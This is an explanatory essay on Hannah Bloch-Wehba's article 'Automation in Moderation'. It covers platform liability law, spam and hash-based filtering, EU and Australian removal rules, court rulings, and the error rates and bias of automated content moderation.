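# Hannah Bloch-Wehba's "Automation in Moderation": automated content filtering, state pressure and platform power

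## The article, the filtering techniques and the liability rules behind them

Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *Automation in Moderation* (2020) is a law article about software that screens what people post online and the laws that push companies to use it. In content moderation, an online platform such as Facebook or YouTube decides whether a user's post breaks its rules or the law, and what to do if it does. A platform can moderate reactively, by reviewing a post after publication, usually because someone has complained, or proactively, by screening posts before anyone sees or reports them. In practice, large platforms rely on software to moderate proactively.

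Bloch-Wehba was an assistant professor at Drexel University's law school when she wrote the article, and later moved to Texas A&M University. The *Cornell International Law Journal* published it in March 2020 (volume 53, pages 41 to 96). It covers developments up to December 2019, so it predates the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on how online services handle illegal content, and discusses the EU's regulation on terrorist content only as a draft.

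In her conclusion, Bloch-Wehba argues that laws shielding platforms from liability for users' posts "prompted and made possible" the shift to automated screening. She also argues that in 2019 governments were contesting and co-opting the same technology to control and watch what users say. Building on both claims, she reads new laws that demand faster or wider removal as a reflection of how deeply platforms and law enforcement are already entangled, even though these laws look like a check on the big platforms.

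The historical claim depends on what the liability rules provide and on what the filters do, and both take some explaining.

### Who answers for a user's post

In the United States the main rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Its two operative parts appear in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. The first bars anyone from treating an online service provider as the publisher or speaker of information someone else supplied. If a user defames a neighbour on a message board, the neighbour can sue the user but not the board. The second protects a provider from liability for blocking, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Section 230 therefore protects a platform whether it leaves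 up a post it knows is unlawful or takes down a lawful one.

The immunity does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims.

Copyright has its own liability rules in Section 512, which Congress added to the copyright statute in 1998. The section is a safe harbour, meaning that it shields companies from liability only if they meet certain conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a company that hosts users' files owes no damages for an infringing upload if it does not know of the infringement, earns nothing directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, and promptly removes the material once it learns of the infringement or receives a proper notice from the copyright owner. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A user who thinks a removal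 was a mistake can send a counter-notice, and the host is then supposed to restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court.

Section 512 expressly does not make protection depend on monitoring, except that hosts must accommodate "standard technical measures". These are tools that copyright owners and service providers have developed together, in an open process, to identify or protect copyrighted works. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, Congress expected this collaboration to produce filtering, but no such measure emerged in nearly a quarter of a century.

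The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 created a similar safe harbour that covered all illegal content, not only copyright infringement. Article 14 protected a host that had no actual knowledge of illegal content, or that removed it quickly after learning of it. Article 15 barred member states from imposing a general monitoring obligation, a duty to check everything users post for signs of illegality. Courts could still order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement. Bloch-Wehba describes both the American and the European safe harbours as notice-and-takedown systems, which is right in substance, though the directive left member states to set up the notice procedure. The Digital Services Act has since taken over these rules, and the February 2024 version of the directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, no longer contains them.

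A platform that simply waited for complaints was therefore safe on both sides of the Atlantic. Why, then, did platforms start to filter?

### From Usenet to the statistical spam filter

Bloch-Wehba begins with spam on Usenet, a decentralised network of discussion groups whose admirers prized it for having no central censor. In 1994 two lawyers, Canter and Siegel, sent an advertisement for their services to groups across the network, under the subject line "Green Card Lottery - Final One?". Users retaliated with floods of hostile messages and a device that rang the lawyers' office through the night until the voicemail was full. They also set up protocols to identify suspected spam and flag or delete it. For Bloch-Wehba, this shows that even a community without a central authority wanted order and was willing to screen posts to get it.

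Social norms of this kind weakened as online services grew and became commercial. Congress passed an anti-spam statute in 2003, but it was hard to enforce, and software worked much better. The turning point in her account is *A Plan for Spam* (2002), an essay by Paul Graham, a programmer who had spent six months writing rules to catch spam by its typical features. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection but also 1.2% of the legitimate mail, and stricter rules caught more legitimate mail.

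Graham instead used word frequencies. His filter starts with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, and counts how often every word occurs in each. If a word occurs 400 times in the spam and 20 times in the legitimate mail, the filter doubles the legitimate count to 40, a deliberate bias against losing good messages. Dividing each count by 4,000 gives 0.10 for spam and 0.01 for legitimate mail. The word's spam probability is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91.

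When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)}$$

In Graham's mail the word "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. A message with both words and no other evidence scores 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%, far above the 90% at which Graham's filter called a message spam. Now add "perl" and "python", two programming languages that scored 0.01 each because they came up in Graham's ordinary correspondence. The result falls to about 25%, and the message gets through. Innocent words count as evidence just as guilty ones do, which a simple blacklist cannot manage. (The formula treats every word as an independent piece of evidence. That is false of real language, but the method tolerates it.)

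On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages. It could also adapt to new spellings. Spammers had begun to write "V1agra" to get past word lists (MCPmag, *Understanding Bayesian Analysis*, 2003), but a filter that keeps updating its word counts soon treats the misspelling as a stronger sign of spam than the real name. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues had proposed a probabilistic filter in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), four years before Graham's 2002 essay, so the essay is better seen as the moment when the approach caught on.

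The mathematics carries over fairly directly to platform moderation, but Graham's plan for each user to train a separate filter does not. He wanted separate filters partly so that users could decide for themselves what counted as spam, whereas a platform's filter applies the platform's definition to everyone.

### Matching known files and judging new ones

Platforms use two broad kinds of filtering tools, which Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020), in *Algorithmic content moderation*, call hash matching and predictive machine learning. Hash matching looks for copies of known content, while predictive machine learning estimates what kind of content a new post is.

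Hash matching uses a mathematical function to turn a file into a short code, the hash. The platform computes the hash of each upload and compares it with a database of hashes from files that someone has already judged unlawful. It doesn't need to store the unlawful files themselves. With an ordinary hash function, resaving or cropping a picture changes the code completely, so a useful system has to tolerate small alterations. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, does this for images of child sexual abuse. Platforms report matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. As Kayyali (2025) explains in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms also share the hashes of images they find so that other companies can catch the same images. Large companies later built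 a similar shared database for terrorist content.

Fingerprinting is a similar technique, but it recognises a song or film by its characteristic features, even when the upload contains only a clip. YouTube has used it in its Content ID system since 2007. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and the system compares every new upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and track who watches it, or leave it up and collect the revenue that would otherwise go to the uploader. The revenue option matters to Bloch-Wehba's account because it made filtering a source of income for copyright owners as well as a means of enforcement.

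Both techniques are limited by their need for a library of known items. An image of child sexual abuse is unlawful whatever the context, so a match is largely enough to establish that it is unlawful. With hate speech, context matters. As Bloch-Wehba points out, German law makes it a crime to display a swastika but exempts art, research and reporting, and filtering with a library of swastikas would flag history lessons as well as propaganda. Nobody could assemble an authoritative collection of hate speech without making political judgments about what belongs in it.

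Platforms use classifiers for material that nobody has seen before. Engineers collect a large number of posts, people label each one as breaking a given rule or not, and the program learns which features go with which label. It then estimates the probability that a new post breaks the rule, much as Graham's filter did for email, though modern classifiers look at far more than word counts. The platform decides how to act on that probability. Kayyali describes hate speech systems that delete a post automatically only at a very high level of confidence and send less certain cases to a human reviewer. Lowering that threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts. By January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also begun using large language models for a second assessment of some posts before acting on them.

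What a classifier needs, then, is labelled examples, and it inherits the judgments of whoever did the labelling.

### Did immunity produce the filters?

Bloch-Wehba argues that because the liability rules let platforms host and remove posts with little fear of lawsuits, platforms were free to experiment and built filters that no law required. Once the filters existed, she argues, lawmakers could demand their use. To connect immunity with experimentation, she relies on the legal scholar Annemarie Bridy, who said of platforms that Section 230 "frees them to develop and experiment with new tools".

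Bloch-Wehba writes that filtering technology is "the direct result" of immunities and safe harbours. Most of the evidence in the article supports the weaker claim that these rules made filtering possible, rather than that they prompted it.

Some of the statute's language favours the stronger reading. One of the aims Congress listed in Section 230 is "to remove disincentives" to the development and use of blocking and filtering technologies. A service that screens posts risks being treated as a publisher, which is liable for what it prints. But Congress was referring to filters that help parents restrict what their children see, and removing a disincentive does not explain why a service would spend money on filtering.

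The individual cases suggest other motives. Spam was a problem because there was so much of it and it annoyed people. Canter and Siegel's message predates Section 230 by two years, and several internet providers cut the pair off because the providers' servers could not carry the traffic. By 2009 spam made up more than 90% of all email. Without filtering, email would have been close to unusable, whatever the law on liability.

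PhotoDNA also fits the claim awkwardly, because Section 230 has never protected platforms from federal prosecution over child sexual abuse material. A company that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it, but no American law that Bloch-Wehba discusses requires it to search. Companies' freedom to choose therefore came mostly from the absence of that duty. To explain why they chose to search, she cites testimony from AOL's director of investigations, who said that the company screened files to protect its business, its reputation and its users. That is a commercial motive, and any platform that depends on advertising would share it, since repellent content drives away the audience that advertisers pay to reach.

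The pressure behind Content ID came from copyright owners. Section 230 does not cover copyright, and Section 512's protection was conditional enough for the media company Viacom to sue YouTube in the same period. Owners found it hopeless to send notices about one video at a time, and they pressed both platforms and legislators for something better. YouTube probably built Content ID at least partly because its legal position was not entirely secure. Bloch-Wehba reports much of this. She also attributes the platforms' screening for terrorist content largely to the European Commission's threats of regulation, which is hard to reconcile with an account of what companies do without legal pressure.

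The second half of her article raises a further difficulty by arguing that new liability pushes platforms towards filters. If that is right, platforms without immunity might well have filtered too, perhaps more aggressively, unless they had refused to host strangers' posts at all. Immunity could then hardly explain why platforms automated moderation, since liability would have led them to do the same.

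The law probably did affect who designed the filters and for what purposes. Because it neither required screening nor punished clumsy screening, companies could choose the categories, thresholds and tolerable error rate themselves, without a public standard of the kind Section 512 had envisaged. This claim is weaker than "direct result", but it is enough for the rest of the argument. Lawmakers could demand filtering because Microsoft, YouTube and Facebook had already shown that it could run at scale, whatever their reasons for building it.

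## How laws and official pressure lead platforms to filter

None of the statutes that Bloch-Wehba examines orders a platform to install a filter, and some expressly disclaim any such duty. She argues that they bring filtering about all the same. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A law makes platforms liable for what users post, or gives them a short deadline for removing it.
2. The law leaves the method of compliance to the platforms.
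3. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can check, so software is the only workable method.
4. The law therefore compels filtering in practice, whatever its text provides.

The argument is strongest where a law requires platforms to stop unlawful posts from appearing at all. YouTube, for example, can't keep a particular song off its site without comparing every upload to that song. But a platform can meet a duty to remove a post within a day of a complaint by having enough staff to handle complaints, because someone has already found the post. Bloch-Wehba treats both duties as part of one trend, but the second puts less pressure on platforms to filter.

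It is normal for a law to set a required result and let industry choose the method, as pollution limits often do. Bloch-Wehba grants that this approach can look like a sensible middle course between detailed commands and self-regulation. But while a factory can emit less than the limit without harming anyone, a platform that removes more than the law requires silences lawful speakers.

Governments also had reasons to want prevention. In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people at two mosques and streamed the attack on Facebook for seventeen minutes. Millions of people saw the video while Facebook and YouTube struggled to take down copies, and footage was still turning up in August. The European Commission had already argued in 2018 that terrorist content does more harm the longer it stays up, because more people see it. If so, removing it after a complaint is often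 too late to prevent much of the harm.

Music companies complained that YouTube paid them less for songs in users' videos than Spotify and similar services paid for licences, a difference they called the "value gap". They blamed the safe harbour, which let YouTube host users' uploads without first agreeing a price. Making the platform liable for those uploads would give copyright owners more bargaining power.

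### Copyright: the Court accepts that filters are necessary

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive applies to services that store large amounts of copyrighted work uploaded by users and profit from organising and promoting it. Such a service is liable for an infringing upload unless it made its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that copyright owners had identified to it. It must also remove infringing material promptly after notice and try to prevent it from being uploaded again.

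Article 17 states that its requirements shall not lead to a general monitoring obligation. Bloch-Wehba agrees with critics who thought this disclaimer was meaningless, including Julia Reda, then a German member of the European Parliament, who wrote that services would "have no choice but to deploy upload filters".

Poland made much the same case when it asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the provisions on blocking uploads because they restricted free expression. In its judgment of April 2022, *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), the Court accepted the factual premise almost entirely, finding that services must in effect review uploads in advance and that, depending on the number and type of files, they need automatic recognition and filtering tools to do so. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The Court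 also attributed the resulting restriction on speech to the EU legislature, not to a private company's choice, because it follows directly from the liability rule.

Poland still lost, because the Court found safeguards in the directive. Under Article 17(7), cooperation between services and copyright owners must not prevent users from posting works that do not infringe copyright, and users may rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Bloch-Wehba's earlier complaint that the directive "places no limitations" on how platforms design or use filters overlooks this provision.

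The Court read Article 17(7) as a duty to achieve a result, which is stricter than the duty to make best efforts to block. It concluded that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. No one can require a service to block a post if the service would first have to make its own legal assessment, such as whether a clip is parody. In such cases the copyright owner may have to wait until the post is up and then send a notice.

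A narrower form of Bloch-Wehba's complaint still holds. The Court did not set an acceptable error rate or explain how anyone should test a filter. Fingerprinting can identify a clip but cannot detect whether someone is joking about it, so under a strict reading of the judgment, platforms could not automatically block many short excerpts.

Germany had already turned the principle into a rule that a machine can apply. Its 2021 implementing statute presumes that some uses are lawful if they take less than half of a work, combine the excerpt with other material, and use no more than 15 seconds of film or sound or 160 characters of text. The service generally has to leave the post up while it resolves any dispute. Length is a crude proxy for lawfulness, but the German rule shows that legislators can regulate the design of filters.

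The judgment leaves another of Bloch-Wehba's objections largely unresolved. Article 17 requires human review of users' complaints, so as uploads increase, platforms can scale up blocking much more easily than they can scale up correcting mistakes.

### Deadlines for removal

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in 2018, required social networks with at least two million registered users in the country to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Bloch-Wehba writes that its burdens "virtually require the use of upload filters". That is too strong, because the deadline applied only after someone complained. She cites Google's report that it used hashing and automated flagging to find unlawful content faster, which is evidence that the law encouraged automation. But Google also wrote that machines could not replace human judgment, and Bloch-Wehba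 herself notes that platforms were expanding their review of posts after publication. In May 2024, the Digital Services Act and an accompanying German statute replaced most of NetzDG.

Australia's 2019 law on "abhorrent violent material", passed within weeks of the Christchurch attack, fits Bloch-Wehba's argument better. The law made it a crime for a service to fail to remove such material "expeditiously", a word it left undefined. A company could commit the offence through recklessness even if nobody had complained, so it had a reason to search for the material itself. The Attorney-General suggested that technology would solve the problem.

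Australian law has since become more explicit. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets a regulator order material removed or blocked, and industry standards under the Act now require some services to detect known child abuse and pro-terror material where technically feasible.

The EU's regulation on terrorist content developed in the opposite direction. The Commission's 2018 draft proposed "proactive measures", which could include automated tools to stop re-uploads and detect new material. The European Parliament preferred "specific measures" short of general monitoring, and wanted authorities to consider a platform's size and means. Bloch-Wehba finished her article before the two sides had agreed, but she reported leaks suggesting that the final text would not require automated filtering. As the leaks suggested, Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since 2022, allows authorities to require specific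 measures but not to oblige a provider to use automated tools.

The regulation is best known for its one-hour deadline. When a national authority sends a removal order identifying the material, the provider must remove that material or block access to it throughout the EU within an hour. This is hard for a small company with no night staff, but meeting the deadline requires people on call more than it requires a filter.

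The EU regulation pushes a provider harder towards filtering once it has received two removal orders within twelve months. An authority can then designate the provider as "exposed to terrorist content" and require it to take specific measures. The provider chooses the measures, but a large platform has few ways to reduce terrorist content without detection software. The European Commission reported in 2024 that it knew of no provider designated by the end of 2023. Ireland's media regulator made its first designations in November 2024, of TikTok, X and Meta's Instagram.

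*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), provides some evidence of how providers respond. It draws on interviews with 62 experts, including police officers, regulators, company staff and academics. FRA found that providers can end up removing lawful posts to avoid designation, and that those designated may adopt intrusive tools that result in general monitoring. This is the mechanism Bloch-Wehba describes, operating under a law that expressly imposes no duty to automate.

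The interviewees also had trouble with the definition's coverage of "glorification" of terrorist offences, because authorities struggle to distinguish it from radical but lawful opinion. A classifier would have to make the same distinction. According to FRA, moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

Interviews can record what practitioners have seen and what worries them, but not how many lawful posts disappeared, and FRA does not present its findings as representative of the EU. Ecorys (2026), a consultancy that evaluated the Dutch statute implementing the regulation, found no evidence of systematic rights infringements or excessive removal of lawful content. FRA also reports that authorities generally try to target only clearly terrorist content. These findings are reassuring about the orders, but they are probably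 weaker evidence about what platforms remove on their own initiative to avoid receiving orders, which is the effect that Bloch-Wehba's argument implies.

The Commission's own evaluation, COM(2026) 643, appeared in November 2026. InfoEUROPA's catalogue entry, *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026), dates it to 26 November, while The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted it on 30 November. Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026. In the data up to April 2025, providers removed the content in 92% of cases.

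The Commission judged the rules effective, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report. However, the 92% figure measures compliance with orders, and Ecorys warns that the effect on the overall availability of terrorist content is difficult to measure.

### Court orders and checks before publication

Courts can also push a platform towards filtering through individual orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a Facebook user had called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf", which the country's courts found defamatory. She wanted Facebook to remove the comment and any identical or "equivalent" post by any user anywhere. Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU ban on general monitoring obligations prevented such an order.

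The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever wrote them, as well as posts that convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. The order must specify what to look for, such as the name of the person defamed, and must not require the platform to make an "independent assessment" of what it finds. The Court reasoned that, within those limits, the platform could rely on automated search tools.

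Bloch-Wehba objects that the Court offered no evidence for its assumption that Facebook could use automated tools to recognise equivalent posts without exercising judgment or screening everyone indiscriminately. Software that looks for the politician's name and the insult would also catch a news report on the case that repeats both without defaming her.

Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the Court, thought identical statements were simple to find, and would have limited the duty to remove equivalent statements to posts by the original user. The Court extended that duty to posts by any user. Bloch-Wehba suspects that the platforms were partly to blame, because they had advertised their technology so heavily to avoid regulation.

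Bloch-Wehba's factual criticism is sound, but it undermines the legal rule less. If no tool can recognise equivalent posts without an independent assessment, an order to remove them does not meet the Court's own condition. However, someone has to prove this to a national judge, who may share the Court's confidence in software. Still, the Court later used the condition in the Polish case to limit what copyright filters may block.

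The distinction between specific and general monitoring is fairly weak, because software that searches for one insult still has to scan every new post. The monitoring is "specific" only in what it looks for, and a platform that complies with enough specific orders will screen all its users' posts for a long list of content.

In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, the Court went further. Someone had used a woman's photographs and telephone number in an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site, falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The site removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

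The Court held that the site's operator was responsible, under data protection law, for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. The safe harbour for hosts does not excuse the operator from these duties.

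A site can't identify the sensitive advertisements without checking all of them, and a busy site will need software to do so. *Russmedia* is therefore clearer evidence of the shift to advance checks than any case available to Bloch-Wehba in 2019, because the law now requires the check itself and lets sites choose only the tool. Lawyers still disagree about how far the ruling applies beyond classifieds sites to social networks.

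### Pressure without a legal duty

Governments can also get results without legislating. Lawyers use the term jawboning for informal pressure on a private company to suppress speech.

In December 2016, under pressure from European governments, several large technology companies announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and recruitment videos. Their consortium, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), came to host the database. The European Commission was still dissatisfied, and in March 2018 it recommended that platforms use automated tools to find terrorist content and share those tools with smaller firms. The recommendation was not binding, but six months later the Commission proposed a regulation on terrorist content.

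After the Christchurch attack, New Zealand and France brought governments and companies together to sign the Christchurch Call, a non-binding agreement, in May 2019. The signatories, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, agreed to speed up work on technology to block uploads of terrorist and violent extremist content. GIFCT promised to invest in fingerprinting and AI for this purpose, and later that year announced it would become an independent organisation. Critics still questioned how much influence the dominant platforms would keep. Because the hash database is formally voluntary, courts and the public have little say over what goes into it.

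This kind of pressure is hard to challenge in court because platforms also have their own reasons to remove such material. The US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views on the government's behalf. Weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue over federal officials' contacts with social media companies because they had not shown that the officials had caused particular removals.

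In Europe, some of the pressure comes from specialised police teams called internet referral units. They look for posts that may break a platform's own rules and report them to the company, which often gives these reports priority. Referrals are not binding. The platform decides under its own terms of service whether to remove the post, and no authority has to establish that it is illegal. FRA notes that referrals lack the safeguards that the regulation attaches to removal orders, which makes it harder to say who is accountable when a post is removed.

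Authorities use referrals far more than orders. The Brussels Times reports almost 190,000 referrals in the period when member states issued some 3,400 orders, or about 56 referrals per order. According to the European Commission, at least 14,615 referrals passed through Europol's system in the second half of 2023, or roughly 2,400 a month. The monthly average since then has been more than twice that.

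The ratio supports Bloch-Wehba's warning that police would come to work through platforms' private rules, but it doesn't prove coercion. Referrals existed before the regulation, and officials told FRA they find them more practical and agile than orders. And the figures count requests, which platforms are free to refuse.

The interaction between orders and referrals is better evidence of pressure. Interviewees told FRA that some providers may remove a post after a referral without properly assessing it, because they expect an order to follow. The European Commission also reported that providers had become more responsive to referrals since the regulation took effect, although the regulation has no specific measures on referrals. The power to issue binding orders can therefore make authorities' informal requests more effective, even though they seldom use it.

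A referral concerns a post that an official has already found, and the platform can handle it without scanning anything else. Referrals lead to filtering only if platforms respond by searching for similar material, for example by adding the post's hash to a shared database. Use of this informal channel is likely to grow. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it would consider revising the regulation and would strengthen voluntary cooperation with online services.

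## Censorship, surveillance and platform power: the case against mandatory filtering

Bloch-Wehba thinks filtering under state pressure does harm, whether the pressure comes from a statute, a court or a police referral. She discusses five harms: censorship, surveillance, "algorithmic control" (biased or unexplained decisions by software), corporate power, and the spread of one region's rules to the rest of the world.

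### Collateral censorship and prior restraint

Bloch-Wehba borrows two ideas about censorship from Jack Balkin, a constitutional law scholar at Yale. One is collateral censorship, which occurs when the state makes one party liable for what another says, and the liable party suppresses lawful speech to protect itself. This happens because the two parties have different incentives. Someone who posts a harsh review of a builder wants to say it and may accept some legal risk. The platform earns almost nothing from the review but could pay heavily for it, so it has reason to delete the review even if it is probably lawful.

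In a prior restraint, the state stops speech before publication instead of punishing the speaker afterwards, so the public never sees the speech and no court has yet found it unlawful. An upload filter has a similar effect. Balkin writes that making companies liable unless they block speech "has many features of a prior restraint", though it is not technically one.

Collateral censorship and prior restraint can each occur without the other. A platform that deletes a published post after a dubious complaint engages in collateral censorship but not prior restraint. A filter that blocks only the exact words a court has ruled defamatory acts before publication, but not out of excessive caution.

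Both ideas also assume that the state is behind the filter. A company that screens uploads to please advertisers may silence just as many people, but it is making its own editorial choice. The strength of this part of the argument therefore depends on the evidence of official pressure, which is much stronger for copyright and terrorist content in Europe than for spam.

Filtering is hardest when lawfulness depends on context, as with a swastika in a German news report. If the shared database of terrorist material holds the hash of an Islamic State video, a filter will flag that video whether a recruiter or a journalist posts it. As the legal scholar Daphne Keller put it, the video "looks the same" in both uses. When YouTube removed white supremacist videos in June 2019, it also took down videos that documented or opposed white supremacy. A platform could send such matches to a human reviewer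 instead of deleting them automatically, though large volumes and short deadlines make that expensive.

### How often filters get it wrong

Bloch-Wehba takes her numerical evidence from copyright. She cites a 2017 study in which Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a random sample of over 1,800 takedown requests made under the American safe harbour. A significant number of the requests misidentified the work or described it too vaguely. Platforms routinely removed material before the user could respond, and users rarely sent counter-notices.

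That study is now old, and it measured the quality of copyright owners' takedown requests, not the accuracy of any platform's filter. But careless automated requests have become a bigger problem since then. Google Search processed more than five billion takedown requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, and many concerned pages that were not in Google's index.

YouTube's Content ID is a better test because it is a real filter working at enormous scale. It made a record 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the claims and won 67% of those disputes, which means they successfully disputed roughly 8.5 million claims, or about one in 300.

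The actual error rate could be higher or lower than one in 300. A claim lapses if the copyright owner doesn't answer within 30 days, so an uploader can win against a valid claim. But many uploaders with good grounds may never dispute a claim. Someone who pursues an appeal to the end risks losing the video and getting a penalty against their channel.

In the preliminary draft *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026), Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues avoided this problem by running their own test. They uploaded various recordings and compositions and compared Content ID's response with each work's copyright status. The matching technology was largely accurate, but nearly half of the uploads that should have drawn no claim drew one.

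Mistaken claims often resulted from incomplete or unverified ownership information. For example, YouTube does not require owners to say when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the copyright has ended. Better recognition software would not fix this, because the software often recognised the music correctly and the ownership records were wrong. Bloch-Wehba's criticism concentrates on a different problem, which is that software cannot understand context.

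The "nearly half" figure applies to the works the researchers chose to test, not to all lawful YouTube videos. Over 90% of YouTube's copyright enforcement diverts advertising revenue and leaves the video up, so a wrongful claim usually costs the uploader money, which is unfair but isn't quite censorship.

Content ID also misses many unauthorised uploads. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes uploads that drew more than 250 million views. One was a Disney film that over 200,000 people watched around the time of its release.

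Evidence on classifiers becomes outdated faster. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained language models several times to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point. The models were about equally accurate on average, but the verdict on roughly 30% of texts could change with the seed. The models sometimes disagreed even about texts on which human labellers were unanimous. A user whose post was flagged because of the seed would have no rule to dispute. These were small models of an older generation, so the 30% figure is probably weak evidence about current systems.

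In mid-2025 Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law finished a year-long review of moderation by large language models. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, she said automated removal was still too risky because the models too often removed acceptable posts and missed harmful ones. She expected them to struggle especially with protests and armed conflicts, because unusual events are scarce in training data. She was more hopeful about using the models to warn people before they post or to explain a removal. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but in 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still considered it an open question whether they would make moderation more precise.

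Even a very accurate filter can stop more lawful posts than unlawful ones. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, 0.1% of them are unlawful, and a filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It stops 990 of the 1,000 unlawful posts and 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful ones, so about 91% of the posts it stops are lawful.

The table adds two possible improvements, again with invented numbers. The last row assumes that a person checks everything the filter stops and that this person's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's.

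| Method | Unlawful posts stopped | Lawful posts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Filter right 99% of the time | 990 | 9,990 |
| Filter right 99% of the time on unlawful posts and 99.9% on lawful ones | 990 | 999 |
| First filter, then a reviewer who is right 95% of the time | about 941 | about 500 |

The result depends heavily on how common unlawful posts are. If half of all uploads were unlawful, the first filter would block 495,000 unlawful posts and only 5,000 lawful ones. A filter that works tolerably well against widespread piracy could therefore do badly against terrorist propaganda, which is rare.

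Bloch-Wehba calls the acceptance of high error rates "a political decision". She grants that over-blocking is, in theory, a design flaw that engineers could correct, and cites the legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren's suggestion that filters could learn to recognise fair uses of copyrighted work. In the table, the reviewer keeps about 9,500 lawful posts from being blocked, but also lets through about 50 more unlawful ones and makes nearly 11,000 posts wait for a decision. Even with such improvements, somebody has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable, and accuracy figures alone can't settle that.

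Bloch-Wehba adds that platforms' incentives to remove "bad content" always seem to outweigh their incentives to avoid mistakes. "Always" is too strong. Platforms depend on what users upload, and by her own account Facebook was campaigning in 2019 against accusations that it discriminated against conservatives, which gave it a reason to remove less.

It is fairer to compare automated filtering with human moderation than with perfection, because people make mistakes too. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that copyright owners made by hand on YouTube and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. This comparison is rough, since people may handle the cases that software finds difficult. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, takes the more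 radical view that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should."

### Who bears the mistakes

A filter that is accurate on average can still be less accurate for some groups. Perspective, a tool from Google and its offshoot Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is. Researchers showed in 2019 that it disproportionately rated posts in African-American English as toxic or rude. A likely cause is that the people who labelled the training examples mistook ordinary features of the dialect for hostility.

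Gomez and colleagues found that verdicts depended on the random seed more often for texts on LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. EFF also points to research by the Center for Democracy and Technology on four languages with little training data, which found persistent inequities in moderation.

Returning moderation to people would not necessarily help, because they may share the labellers' prejudices. With a classifier, a researcher who has access can at least run thousands of test posts through it and measure any bias.

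Bias can also enter through the choice of what to look for. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed had been flagged by AI before any person saw it. But Facebook banned white nationalism and white separatism only after the Christchurch attack in March 2019, and the ban at first covered only posts that used those terms explicitly. Bloch-Wehba attributes the imbalance to years of security policy that treated ordinary features of Muslim life as possible signs of radicalisation.

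There are other explanations. The Islamic State was an identifiable organisation that published official videos, which are easy to hash, while white nationalism is harder to separate from ordinary politics. Bloch-Wehba's complaint here is that platforms removed too little, which they could fix by filtering more. The complaint counts against mandatory filtering mainly if governments' priorities decide whom the filters target, because then a stronger mandate would increase the bias.

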